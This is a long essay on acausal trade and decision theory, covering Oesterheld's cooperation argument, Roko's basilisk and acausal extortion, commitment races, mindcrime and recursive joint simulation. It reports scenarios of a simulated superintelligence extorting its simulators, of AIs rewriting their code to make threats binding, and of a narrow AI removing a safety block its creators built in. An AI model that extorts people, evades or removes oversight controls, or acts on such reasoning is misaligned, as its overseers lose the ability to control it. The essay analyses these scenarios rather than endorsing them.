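Knowing too much about the other agents can remove the reason to cooperate. Oesterheld describes a game in which twenty similar people each choose in private. Cooperating gives every other player $2, while defecting gives the player herself $5. Each gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. One player is about to post a card marked "cooperate" when a postal worker with an almost perfect record of prediction tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice now gives her hardly any further evidence about theirs, so she changes her card to get the $5. She would have the same reason to defect if he had told her that all 19 would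 cooperate. If he tells everyone his predictions, nearly everyone defects.

Program games work best when players can read each other's code, but under Oesterheld's argument A's ignorance of B is an advantage. The less A knows about B's choice from other sources, the more evidence A's own choice can provide about B's. For players who learn too much, Oesterheld proposes *updatelessness*, which means acting as they would have committed themselves to act before they heard the prediction.

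He doesn't expect the dependence on any single stranger to be strong, so he relies on there being many of them. Suppose 99.99 per cent of agents have never considered the argument and their choices have no connection with ours. If a billion others have considered it, and our cooperation raises each one's probability of cooperating by 1 percentage point, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. The indifferent majority may benefit from our help without returning it, but that doesn't reduce the cooperation we can expect from the others.

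One objection is that our choices might depend only on those of near-copies, who would mostly share our values, leaving little to trade. Oesterheld replies that evidential decision theory doesn't determine what an agent wants, so suitable partners are possible. This doesn't establish how strongly their choices depend on ours, and Oesterheld admits that there is no agreed method for working that out.

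If one person's reasoning settles what everyone does, that person still can't use it to get special treatment. A player called Dennis might conclude that everyone should cooperate except Dennis, but his reason for favouring Dennis is that he is Dennis. Players who reason similarly would each favour themselves for the same reason, so another player, Dana, would conclude that everyone should cooperate except Dana.

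Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what we do, so that our cooperation makes them defect. Oesterheld thinks evolution would rarely produce such agents, and he adds a mathematical argument. Three agents can't each always do the opposite of the other two, because if the first and third both do the opposite of the second, they match each other. More generally, covariance measures how much two choices tend to match. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, an average agent's covariances with all the others can't total less than −1/4, however large the group, but in a group of 1,001 they can total as much as 250. He takes this as a reason to act as if positive correlations outweigh negative ones, though he isn't sure the argument works.

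The idea remains a minority interest. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published Oesterheld's paper, lists later work up to 2025 in its *Overview* but says the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

### A compromise between values

If A decides to cooperate, it still has to decide what to make. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld recommends that all agents that accept the argument maximise the same weighted sum of all their utilities, with no agent giving extra weight to its own.

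A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose *n* agents always make the same choice. Each can gain *b* for itself or give *c* to each of *k* agents chosen at random from the group. If all help, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of receiving *c* from each of the *n* helpers, so it expects *kc* in total. Helping is therefore better whenever *kc* is greater than *b*, and an agent's own values get no priority.

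Agents who favour themselves even slightly can miss such gains. Suppose each of two agents must choose between taking 10 units of utility for itself and giving 11 to the other. If each counts its own utility at 1.2 times the other's, it values its own 10 units at 12, which is more than 11, so it takes them. Each ends up with 10 units, when both would have had 11 if both had given.

Choosing fair weights is harder, because utilities have no natural common unit. The obvious method is to scale each agent's utility from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. But if the scaled utilities are weighted equally, a millionaire might devote half her resources to a beggar's wishes and get little back, so she would have no reason to join. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same gain from the compromise, though he leaves open how to measure that gain.

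Sometimes no weights work. In one of his examples, three players own cakes in two flavours:

| | Owns | Values |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | vanilla twice as much as strawberry |
| **Player 2** | 3 vanilla | strawberry four times as much as vanilla |
| **Player 3** | 1 strawberry | both equally |

Everyone gains if player 1 gets one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 gets one strawberry cake, and player 3 gets two vanilla cakes. But maximising a weighted sum gives all the strawberry cake to the player with the highest weighted value for it, and all the vanilla cake to the player with the highest weighted value for that. Unless there is a tie, at least one of the three players gets nothing.

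The time at which agents settle the weights also matters. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will share control of a cake machine. One values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Each agent will be able to send 1 cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other, but they don't yet know which flavour the machine makes. If the flavours are equally likely, three policies have these results:

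| Policy | Value to the agent that likes the flavour more | Value to the other | Average for each agent beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to itself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| All cake goes to whoever likes it more | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

The last policy is the best one to agree on in advance, but once the machine turns out to make vanilla, the strawberry-lover would do better with no deal. Oesterheld thinks the strawberry-lover should keep to the policy anyway. The promise he defends, which concerns weights, is much like the kind Armstrong leaves out of his basic model.

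Agents can be perfectly similar and agree on weights, yet still not know who should do what. In another of Oesterheld's examples, twenty people can each send a telegram, and if exactly five do so, each of those five wins a billion dollars. All twenty want exactly five telegrams to be sent, but since they reason alike, none can work out whether to be one of the five. Their best option is for each to send one with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. Distant agents face the same problem if they want, say, a single proof of some theorem to exist somewhere, but not if each one's contribution adds to the total whatever the others do.

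### An illustration with invented numbers

These invented figures show how existence, dependence and numbers combine. Suppose an act lowers A's utility by 1 unit. A possible partner exists with probability 0.1, and its help would give A 10 units. Dependence is 0.2, meaning that a partner that exists is 20 percentage points more likely to help if A acts. The expected return is 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2 units, which is less than the 1 unit A would lose, so the act isn't worth doing.

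With 1,000 such partners, the expected return is 200. A still pays only 1, because a single decision is evidence about all of them.

This assumes that every partner would help A in particular. If each partner instead helps one agent picked at random from 1,000 candidates that include A, the return falls back to 0.2. The number of agents also cancels out in Oesterheld's simplified calculation, because a larger group contains more helpers but also more agents for them to help. Large numbers matter only when one act can benefit many agents at once. If 1,000 civilisations want more paperclips to exist and don't care where they are, one paperclip benefits all of them.

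The partners must also find the deal worthwhile. If A is the only civilisation that cares about animals, each of the 1,000 has one possible partner. With the same figures, each would expect a return of 0.2 for giving up 1, so it would decline. A's estimate of 0.2 for the dependence would then be wrong. The trade needs many civilisations on both sides, or acts that give the recipient much more relative to what the actor gives up.

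If each of the 1,000 partners independently exists with probability 0.1, about 100 exist. About 20 more of them will help if A acts than if A does not, so A is very likely to get something. This calculation may look like Pascal's mugging, because it multiplies small probabilities by large numbers. But in Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for money in return for an enormous reward that he will almost certainly not deliver. Oesterheld illustrates the difference with a box of a million balls. If each ball independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls.

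But the 0.2 could instead be the chance A gives to the theory that unlike agents' choices depend on each other at all, in which case A's doubts are not independent. The average return is still 200, but A has an 80 per cent chance of getting nothing, however many partners there are. Oesterheld allows for this by making an exception for readers who doubt the underlying assumptions. A may still think the bet is good at 20 per cent. The comparison with Pascal's mugging would be fair if A put the theory's chances at one in a billion and relied on an immense number of partners to make up for it.

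### Rival partners

Some of the 1,000 partners may want the opposite of what A's act achieves. Let *s* be the share that do, and suppose they want it as strongly as the rest want the act. These rivals are more likely to help A if it refrains, so each one subtracts as much from the expected return as a friendly partner adds. The return becomes 200 × (1 − 2*s*), which is 160 if 10 per cent are rivals, 40 if 40 per cent are, and zero if half are. A gives up 1 by acting, so it breaks even when 49.75 per cent are rivals. If well over half are rivals, A has a reason to refrain even if it would give up nothing by acting.

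Critics of acausal trade compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A common reply to the wager is that a different god might reward unbelief, and nobody can say which god is more likely. Similarly, for every distant agent that would reward A for making paperclips, one can imagine another that would reward A for making none.

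If A has no idea which kind is more common, the objection succeeds. A's best estimate of *s* is then one half, and the expected return is zero however many partners there are. Only A's average estimate of *s* matters, because the return falls linearly as *s* rises, so uncertainty about *s* is not enough to produce this result. An agent that thought *s* might be anything from 10 to 70 per cent, with an average of 40, would still expect a return of 40.

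So the objection depends on the act. A knows of no reason why evolved creatures elsewhere would favour or oppose paperclips, and for any partner someone makes up, there is an equally plausible rival. But human moral traditions commonly condemn suffering, and few value it for its own sake. If other civilisations arose in roughly the way humanity did, this is some evidence that *s* is well below half for an act that reduces suffering. The evidence is weak because it all comes from one species.

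Oesterheld accepts that rivals' efforts cancel out. When something has about as many supporters as opponents, he advises both sides not to act on it. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who observes that charities for and against gun control could each move some of their funds to a cause they both support, without changing the balance between them. A could likewise leave contested matters alone and look for acts that few agents oppose.

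### Too many agents to survey

Another objection is that nobody could calculate what every possible agent would decide. There are far more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe, too many for even a superintelligence to work through. Agents with one particular wish might make up less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the possibilities, too small a share to be worth considering.

However, the illustration uses averages rather than examining each partner, much as a life insurer sets premiums without knowing when any particular customer will die. A vast number of possible agents is a greater obstacle to simulation than to this kind of reasoning. A would have to choose which agents to simulate, and the results would reveal little about the rest unless the sample was fair. To draw a fair sample, A would already need to know a good deal about the whole population. This supports Critch's preference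 for reasoning, but for a different reason from the amount of computation that nested simulations require.

A also needs evidence to estimate averages. An insurer has death records for many people, but A may know of only one civilisation, its own, and no distant agent can ever report whether A's estimates were right. The result is also very sensitive to these estimates. If dependence is 0.0001 instead of 0.2, the return from 1,000 partners falls from 200 to 0.1, and the act is no longer worthwhile. With a million partners and the same low dependence, the return is 100, and the act is worthwhile again. A has no measurements from which to determine which of these cases it is in.

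The problem is harder in an infinite universe. Oesterheld notes that most multiverse theories imply infinitely many agents. Armstrong leaves infinities out of his model because it isn't clear how to compare outcomes across infinitely many separate regions. In an infinite population, the share of rivals depends on the order of counting. Listing two friendly agents for every rival makes the share a third, and listing the same agents in a different order can make it two thirds. A would therefore need a rule for counting its partners before it could tell whether they cancel out.

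## Whether reasoning is safer than simulation

Predicting a distant agent could harm the predictor or somebody else, even if the prediction is correct and takes little compute. *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, lists four dangers for an AI that tries to model alien civilisations, which might contain *superintelligences*, minds far more capable than any human's.

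- The AI simulates a hostile superintelligence, and the simulated mind escapes.
- The AI commits *mindcrime*, by modelling conscious beings in so much detail that it creates them and harms them.
- The AI gives in to blackmail, having worked out what a distant agent will do if it refuses.
- The AI comes to believe that it is itself in a simulation, and that a distant agent controls what it experiences.

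Escape and mindcrime both seem to require a running mind, so Critch's preference for arguments over simulations should help with them. But blackmail requires only a belief about what another agent would do, which an agent can reach by argument.

### A simulated mind that escapes

A simulated mind can influence the people running the simulation without breaking any software. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post (ASI stands for "artificial superintelligence"), illustrates this with a story. In 2050, people with a trustworthy superintelligence simulate how history might have gone otherwise. In half of the simulations, an AI that wants only paperclips has consumed the Earth. The simulated AI knows that some civilisations will simulate it, and it warns them that although they can switch it off, something like it will survive elsewhere in the universe,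 simulate them, and torture them unless it finds them making paperclips. The people check its code, see that the threat is sincere, and start making paperclips.

If A proves theorems about B instead, A isn't running an agent that could try to influence it. How much this helps depends on what A wants to know. If A asks what B would say to it, a correct answer contains B's message, which is just as persuasive whether A deduced it or ran B and listened. The commenter who expected players of the Open Strategy Dictator Game to write texts that sway any language model was worried about the effect of reading those texts, and nobody in that game simulates anyone else.

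If A asks only whether B cooperates, the one-word answer leaves little room for manipulation. A simulator can be just as strict, as the ε program is when it takes only "cooperate" or "defect" from its simulations. But simulation carries an additional risk, because a hostile program running on A's computers might exploit a flaw in them. Reasoning about the program avoids this risk because A never runs it.

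### Mindcrime

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "mindcrime" for harm that happens inside a computer. If a computation can be conscious or otherwise matter morally, a machine could hurt enormous numbers of beings while appearing only to think. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) take this possibility seriously enough to ask how humans should live alongside such minds, though they warn that ordinary human norms won't always fit them.

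Prediction matters here because accurate models tend to resemble what they model. Yudkowsky, in *Mindcrime*, gives the example of an aeroplane. A rough model might include only its shape, mass and engine power. An engineer's model must also include the airflow over the wings and the forces on the fan blades, and the more it predicts, the more the computation resembles a simulated flight. Similarly, if a machine's best model for predicting a man called Fred works much as Fred's mind does, the model may be a person too, though not necessarily Fred.

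The machine may also test thousands or millions of hypotheses about Fred. If he might be unhappy, some of those hypotheses are unhappy people. When new evidence rules out a hypothesis, the machine stops running it, which Yudkowsky regards as killing someone.

Mutual simulation would do this routinely. When two copies of the ε program meet with ε at 0.05, they start an average of 38 simulated runs in addition to the two real ones. If the programs were civilisations deliberating about a bargain, each simulated run might contain a population that exists only until the run returns its answer. A simulator could avoid killing these people by saving their states and letting them continue later, but it would still be responsible for whatever they suffered during the run.

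One remedy would be a test that tells the machine which computations are safe to run. Yudkowsky calls it a *nonperson predicate*. It gives one of two answers, "not a person" or "don't know". It may answer "don't know" about any number of rocks and weather systems, but it must never answer "not a person" about a person. A test that certifies only the empty computation meets this standard and is useless. A useful one would have to certify models good enough to predict human beings, and Yudkowsky gives three reasons to expect this to be very hard:

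- Philosophers disagree deeply about which programs are conscious, if any are.
- No broad class of programs is safe as a whole. Models of gravity look harmless, but a large enough system of orbiting bodies could encode a computer, and the computer could encode people.
- A capable machine that is barred from the most effective ways of modelling people will look for the next best way, which may turn out to contain a person in some form nobody thought to exclude.

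Abstract reasoning doesn't entirely avoid the difficulty, because the reasoner itself might have conscious parts. Yudkowsky imagines a case where the most efficient way to manage a computer's memory is to use a component reflective enough to be a person. A machine that proved theorems about distant civilisations without simulating them could still contain many such components.

### When a model becomes a simulation

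Suppose again that the last line of B's program tells it to cooperate whatever it has calculated, and that the calculation contains the whole life of a conscious being. A can prove from the last line alone that B will cooperate, so A has clearly predicted B by reasoning, without simulating that life or creating anyone.

Suppose A can't find a shortcut, so its proof has to record every step of B's program. The proof then contains the same steps as a run of the program, and Lewis was right that a replica can consist of marks on paper. If running B creates a person, it is hard to see why producing and checking this proof would not. So A has simulated B in every way that matters morally.

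The unclear cases lie between these two. A might predict how B's ruler will decide by working through her memories, fears and reasons in the order she would consider them, without modelling her neurons. Some philosophers think consciousness is a pattern of thought, which this model would partly preserve, but nobody knows whether it preserves enough to be conscious.

A precise definition of simulation might settle such cases, but *Monk Treehouse* (2018) explains why one is hard to find. An obvious definition is that a physical system simulates a program if their parts can be matched so that changing a part of one has the same consequences as changing the matching part of the other. The counterexample is an order of monks who calculate a program by moving heavy stones in a treehouse. One badly placed stone would bring the treehouse down, so on the other side they move a second set of stones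 according to a different program, which they have proved will always balance the first.

The monks are clearly calculating the first program, but by the proposed definition they aren't simulating it. Moving a single stone would make the treehouse fall over, whereas the program would keep running with one symbol changed. Letting each change also put a prop under the tree would repair the definition here, but if a change can add new structures, it could also add a computer to empty air, and the air would then count as simulating the program too.

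Even a search for proofs may involve running conscious minds. If the bounded FairBot's limit is high enough, some of the strings it checks are step-by-step records of conscious minds, including minds that have nothing to do with the opponent. As in the case of the ruler, it is unclear whether checking such a record amounts to running the mind. A method that constructs a short argument directly, as someone who already knows Payor's lemma can, avoids the problem.

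Abstract reasoning reduces the risk of mindcrime when the argument is much shorter than the deliberation it predicts. It helps least with an opponent so complex that you can only predict what it will do by following its thoughts.

### Acausal extortion

In the paperclip bargain, B gives animals happy lives because it expects A to make paperclips. B could instead breed animals and make them suffer unless A makes paperclips. No message passes in this case either, so A learns of the threat only by working out what sort of agent B is. *Acausal extortion* is a supposed threat of this kind, which works only because the target reasons about the agent that makes it.

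The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, which the LessWrong user Roko proposed in July 2010. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains the structure with an earlier agent and a later one. The later agent's program rewards the earlier agent if she left it a large sum of money and harms her if she did not. The earlier agent knows this program exactly and is certain that it will run. She therefore has a reason to pay, even though the agent threatening her does not exist yet.

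Roko's later agent was a superintelligence built to pursue what humanity would want after fuller reflection. It would want to exist as soon as possible so that it could prevent more harm. Roko suggested that it might therefore commit to punishing people who had known about the risks of human extinction but had not given all their spare income to reduce them. People who had thought about the argument would be the most likely targets, because they could better imagine the AI's reasoning.

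*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko concluded nobody should build such an AI, although writers often describe his post as a plea for donations. Most LessWrong users who replied rejected his argument. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, and outsiders took the ban as evidence that the site's users believed in the basilisk. Yudkowsky later explained that he thought Roko's scenario was obviously wrong but that some variant might be dangerous, and that people who believe they have found a dangerous idea shouldn't publish it.

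In Roko's case, unlike the one between A and B, the two agents are not fully distant. The earlier agent's actions shape the later agent's world, so the later agent can check whether the earlier one complied. B can never check what A did, so the two-way objection to acausal trade also applies to B's threats. Anyone who thinks the choices of strangers hardly depend on each other should expect little acausal trade and few effective threats.

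### Whether the threat is empty

Commenters on Roko's post objected that the later agent would have no reason to carry out its threat. By the time it exists, the earlier agent has already complied or refused, and punishing her would only use up resources. An agent that follows causal decision theory would reason this way, and anyone who read its program would know that it wouldn't carry out the threat.

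Someone who believes in acausal trade can't rely on this objection, because causal decision theory rules out the trade as well. In a 2014 statement reprinted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky concedes that most challenges to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma also implicitly challenge this objection.

The statement gives a second reason to doubt the threat. A blackmailer would most like its target to believe in the punishment and give in, without having to carry it out. This is like persuading the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate and then defecting. A target should therefore give in only if she knows the blackmailer well enough to rule out a bluff. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. He also asked why anyone would try. The target of a threat gains nothing from making it credible, whereas two agents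 that want to trade both gain from understanding each other.

Yudkowsky says there are further obstacles but won't describe them, in case someone finds a way around them. Nobody else can evaluate these obstacles, so readers shouldn't give them much weight.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 post by LessWrong moderator Raemon, makes the same point about knowledge. Raemon argues that making a specific, conditional deal with an AI requires modelling it in very high resolution. He would want a brain at least the size of a planet before he tried, and a human's vague picture of a future AI is far less detailed than such a deal requires.

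*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post from April 2026 that readers voted down, disputes several of these replies. It suggests that the agent could spend fewer resources on punishment by carrying it out in only a small, randomly chosen share of the universes where it exists. That would also weaken the threat, since the target would face only a small chance of punishment.

Its author also considers an objection from another user, that many different AIs might one day exist and each would want people to help it and not its rivals. Nobody could tell which to obey, and obeying one might provoke another. The author replies that AIs which use acausal reasoning should be good at coordinating, and could agree on a joint demand. A commenter answers that AIs without human values probably differ from one another as much as they differ from those with human values, so they would have no particular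 reason to cooperate. I don't know of anything that would settle this, but the author's reply fails if some potential rivals stay out of the agreement.

Limited knowledge of distant agents protects humans only as long as humans do the reasoning. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who developed one of the decision theories that support acausal cooperation, agreed in a comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work. But he was "pretty worried" about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human values, because such an AI might be able to model distant agents well enough for extortion to work. He also thought that fully understanding the problem would require solving philosophical questions that people are unlikely to solve soon without a superintelligence's help.

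Critch's argument that prediction can take little computation makes this worry more pressing. Few agents could be blackmailers or victims if predicting a stranger took a planet-sized computer, but many more could be if a short argument is enough. An agent that has studied B closely enough to trade with it may also have learned enough for B's threats to be credible. One reader who had been anxious about extortion for about ten months found Critch's essay more frightening because arguing about what some entity might do is much easier than simulating it.

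### A policy of ignoring threats

Yudkowsky's 2010 reply to Roko contained a more general defence, which is to accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at blackmail. He admitted that he couldn't yet prove formally that this works, but an example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose B gains 10 if A complies and loses 1 if it has to carry out the threat. If A complies with probability *r*, a B that always carries out its threats gains 10*r* − (1 − *r*) = 11*r* − 1 on average. If A never complies, B loses 1, so a B that predicts A correctly won't make the threat.

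The threat becomes profitable once *r* passes 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If B can't tell its targets apart and knows only that one in five gives in, it gains 1.2 per target on average by threatening everybody, including the four in five who never give in. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* makes a similar argument about people. Some are so disturbed by the basilisk that they might comply, and no individual can be sure that a future AI would treat her differently from them.

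But if B is distant and bases its decision on the average, A changes almost nothing by paying, so it still has no reason to comply, though it may suffer from the threat anyway. This argument against complying doesn't apply in Roko's case, because the later agent can check who paid.

Ignoring threats also requires knowing which demands are threats. Suppose B would have kept some animals in poor conditions anyway, and will treat them better if A makes paperclips. This could be an offer or a threat depending on the baseline A uses, and B may use a different one.

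### Racing to commit first

A policy of ignoring threats is a *commitment*, a decision that an agent makes in advance and won't revise even when revising it would benefit the agent. A blackmailer can make commitments too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

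Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will race to commit. They threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to any threat they believe, so whoever commits first can control what the others do. "First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, so distance doesn't protect them. If A works out that B has already committed, A must yield or accept the conflict, like a driver in a game of Chicken who sees that the other car has no steering wheel.

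Agents in the race gain by committing before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo gives the example of two AIs that each resolve, early on, to punish bullies severely, but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One regards any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying, which is the bargain with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

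The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules can differ considerably. Suppose the best available bargains range from 5 for the first AI and 10 for the second, to 10 for the first and nothing for the second, including every mixture of the two. The Nash solution gives the first AI 5 and the second 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If the first AI has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the second to the Nash rule, each sees the other's reasonable demand as attempted extortion. Both then carry out their commitments, which leads to a war neither wanted.

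Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee this problem and choose better commitments. He replies that they might, but that the pressure to commit early makes them choose while they know less than they will later. Another objection is that humans rarely make threats that would also hurt the threatener if carried out. He answers that an AI could bind itself simply by changing its code, and might have less reason to fear for its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, but in 2020 he added that he considered it one of the most important things to think about.

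*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes that agents commit to their demands before simulating each other. An agent that does this can't be swayed by the other side's threats, and it need not hurry, because nothing happens until it chooses to simulate the other side. The paper also proposes that each side punish excessive demands in proportion. Suppose two agents share a pie and each demands 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond the remaining 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so a small misjudgement loses them only a little. By the same rule, demands of 55 per cent leave each side with 35, and demands of 60 per cent leave each with 20.

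Within days, the post's author had found two problems. The first is that an agent deciding what to demand might accidentally imagine the other side accurately. Abstract reasoning is more dangerous than simulation in this respect because it takes so little effort. An agent can put off running a simulation, which is a deliberate act, but it is much harder to think about a fair division with a stranger without reaching any correct conclusion about what the stranger will insist on.

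The second problem is that an agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to any opponent that bound itself without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, since by definition the exception can't encourage anyone who knows about it. But if agents do add it, opponents that blindly bound themselves to extreme demands benefit, and the race to commit resumes. A commenter suggested refusing unfair demands even from an opponent that can no longer change its mind, because the refusal punishes the earlier decision to become such an opponent. The author thought this might be the better answer but was unsure whether it would work. The earlier decision would have to depend on the refusal, and again nobody knows how to measure that kind of dependence between strangers.

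### Not thinking about distant minds

Arbital proposes the much blunter safeguard of designing the first advanced AIs not to think about aliens at all. According to Arbital, no known task for an AI with limited goals requires thinking about distant superintelligences. The rule would cover arguments as well as simulations, so the AIs would give up acausal trade to be safe from acausal threats. It would also be hard to enforce, because an intelligent system has ordinary reasons to think about aliens, such as explaining why astronomers have seen no sign of them.

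A commenter on the same page found the danger of simulating a hostile mind "really unconcerning". They argued that it would arise only if developers were making such hopelessly slow progress that speculating about aliens was a better route to powerful AI. They also argued that an AI with that much computing power would be thinking about its own thinking, so the danger would depend on whether it could judge its own weaknesses, a problem its designers have to solve anyway. The commenter added that researchers who raise strange concerns on thin evidence make it harder for others to raise strange concerns that are real.

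The reply was that the danger concerns a powerful AI whose goals keep it from using most of its power. Such an AI might contain a smaller, hostile simulated mind without that restraint. This answers the first objection, since the AI is already powerful without help from aliens. It doesn't show that the AI would ever have reason to simulate such a mind in detail, and the person replying agreed that this danger would not be high on a list of dangers to explain to sceptics.

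*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* objects that a ban might not last. It describes an AI with one narrow task and a built-in block against thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI reads a novel in which people hunt a correspondent whose slow replies suggest that he is not on Earth. It starts to wonder whether its creators are who they seem to be, and notices that its thoughts keep failing at a certain point. Its creators may have put the block there to protect it, but a hostile alien mind posing as them would want a block in the same place. The AI removes the block to find out which explanation is true.

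The author would prefer to make the AI robust to manipulation but has no idea how, and admits that the case rests on a single scenario. That scenario also assumes the AI can detect the block and remove it. Even so, it shows that a ban has a real weakness, because an AI with good intentions could have a good reason to break it. Yudkowsky suggests designing agents for tasks that don't require detailed models of humans or other minds, a milder restriction that avoids some of this problem. It would reduce the risks of mindcrime and escape, but the agent could still reason in general terms and so would still be open to threats.

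### Readers who are frightened

Some people find the subject distressing. Raemon writes that about once a month LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user who is worried about the basilisk or something like it. Explanations seldom help, because the user thinks of an exception that the explanation did not cover. He suspects many of these users are caught in a loop of anxiety that more thinking makes worse.

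Several people told Critch that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of someone they knew. He blames the way people present the subject, which gives too much attention to the worst imaginable bargains. He has proved theorems about when such cooperation is possible, and he believes careful reasoning shows that merely knowing about it poses no great danger. He advises people to think about what many civilisations could agree on instead of fixating on one that might treat them badly.

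The case against worrying is strong for humans because it doesn't depend on the disputes about more capable reasoners. Nobody today can model a distant superintelligence in the detail that a credible threat would need. Raemon adds that if thinking about extortion were dangerous, thinking about it more would be the wrong response.

He recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends, and finding something else interesting to think about. He also suggests asking a friend for one or two conversations with a clear end, preferably in person, and seeing a therapist or psychiatrist if the thoughts persist. He guesses that depression or anxiety plays a part in more than 30 per cent of cases that last over a month. These are first guesses, since he has not watched anyone go from very worried to at ease. But he knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously, and they are not worried about extortion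 and get on with their lives.

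## Agents that may themselves be inside a simulation

Suppose B runs a copy of A, watches whether the copy cooperates, and then makes the same choice toward A. A follows causal decision theory and simulates nobody. If the copy and its surroundings are accurate enough, A has *self-locating doubt*, meaning that it can't tell whether it is the original or the copy, even if it knows exactly what B is doing.

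If the copy wants the original to earn money, the doubt changes what A should do. With Hofstadter's payoffs:

- If A is the original, defecting earns it $1 or $2 more than cooperating.
- If A is the copy, cooperating makes B cooperate, which earns the original $3 or $4 more.

A does better to cooperate if it puts the probability of being the copy above 40 per cent, as it does at even odds. If A is the copy, its choice causes B's, so A has a reason to cooperate even if it doesn't believe that its choice is evidence about B's or that one algorithm is running in two places.

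If B proved a theorem about A instead of running a copy, A could be confident that it was the original. If A followed causal decision theory, it would then defect, because only simulation gives such an agent a reason to cooperate. A functional decision theorist would cooperate either way, since it regards B's proof as depending on its own decision.

### Watching simulations together

In the opening example, B must return cooperation when it could profit by defecting. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies an arrangement that gives both agents a reason to cooperate. A device obtains both agents' code, simulates their game, and shows them the result before they choose.

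A single simulation achieves nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who have watched it know that they are real and that their choices can no longer affect each other, so both defect. The recursive version therefore gives the simulated agents a device too, and so on down. To stop the chain from running forever, each device has a 1 per cent chance of refusing to simulate. A short chain might go like this:

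1. The real agents wait while their device starts a simulation. The agents inside it wait while their own device starts another. In that inner simulation, the device refuses.
2. The innermost agents have nothing to watch, so they choose at once. Both cooperate.
3. The agents one level up see this and choose.
4. The real agents see both earlier results and choose. Only their choices determine the payoffs.

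The agents in step 3 have watched one simulation. Real agents would have seen the same thing if the chain had been one level shorter, so the simulated agents have no way to tell that they aren't real.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen someone defect in a simulation, in which case they defect. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1 per cent chance of being real, however many simulations it has watched. If it cooperates, the real agent gets $3. If it defects and is real, it gets $5. If it defects and is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and defect too, and the real agent gets $1. Defecting is therefore worth 0.01 × $5 + 0.99 × $1 = $1.04 on average.

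The chain can be short. If the device refuses with probability *r*, defecting is worth 1 + 4*r* dollars, which is at most $3 when *r* is at most a half. When *r* is exactly a half, the device runs only one simulation on average.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that recursive joint simulation is strategically equivalent to a repeated game in which the probability of another round equals the probability that the device agrees to simulate. Any given strategies earn the same expected payoffs in both, once the repeated game's total is scaled to an average per round. The innermost simulation starts last but finishes first, so it corresponds to the first round, and the real choice corresponds to the last. If *p* is the probability of continuing, the real choice comes after exactly *k* earlier rounds with probability *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*), which is also the weight of round *k* + 1 in the repeated game.

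Known results about repeated games therefore carry over for any number of players, including the folk theorem if refusals are rare enough. Some possible outcomes are bad. Two agents who always defect are still in equilibrium, and one agent can force the other to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. Kovařík and colleagues expect people to use the device only if they all gain from it, since each would have to hand the decision to an agent that the device can simulate. But a distant agent has no such veto, because others can simulate it without its consent.

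Most rules for assigning probabilities under self-locating doubt give the same answer here, though philosophers disagree about which rule is right. Problems usually arise when someone faces the same choice more than once and can't tell the occasions apart. In this arrangement, each agent knows how many simulations it has watched before it chooses, and only one pair of agents in the chain has watched that number.

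### What the copies must want and know

The simulated agents must care about the real outcome rather than their own simulated money. If each copy wanted the payoff in its own simulation, it would defect, because the retaliation would fall on the agents one level up. Kovařík and colleagues think designers would naturally tell an AI to care about the real world. They contrast this with a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a villain called Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a copy of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. That threat relies on Dr. Evil's fear for himself, so it wouldn't sway an agent that cared only about what happened outside the simulation.

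The copies must also be unable to discover that they are copies. Some philosophers hold that a simulation can't be conscious. If so, a conscious agent would know that it was real. Kovařík and colleagues reply that an AI receives information about its surroundings as a stream of bits, and a simulator can in principle supply the same stream.

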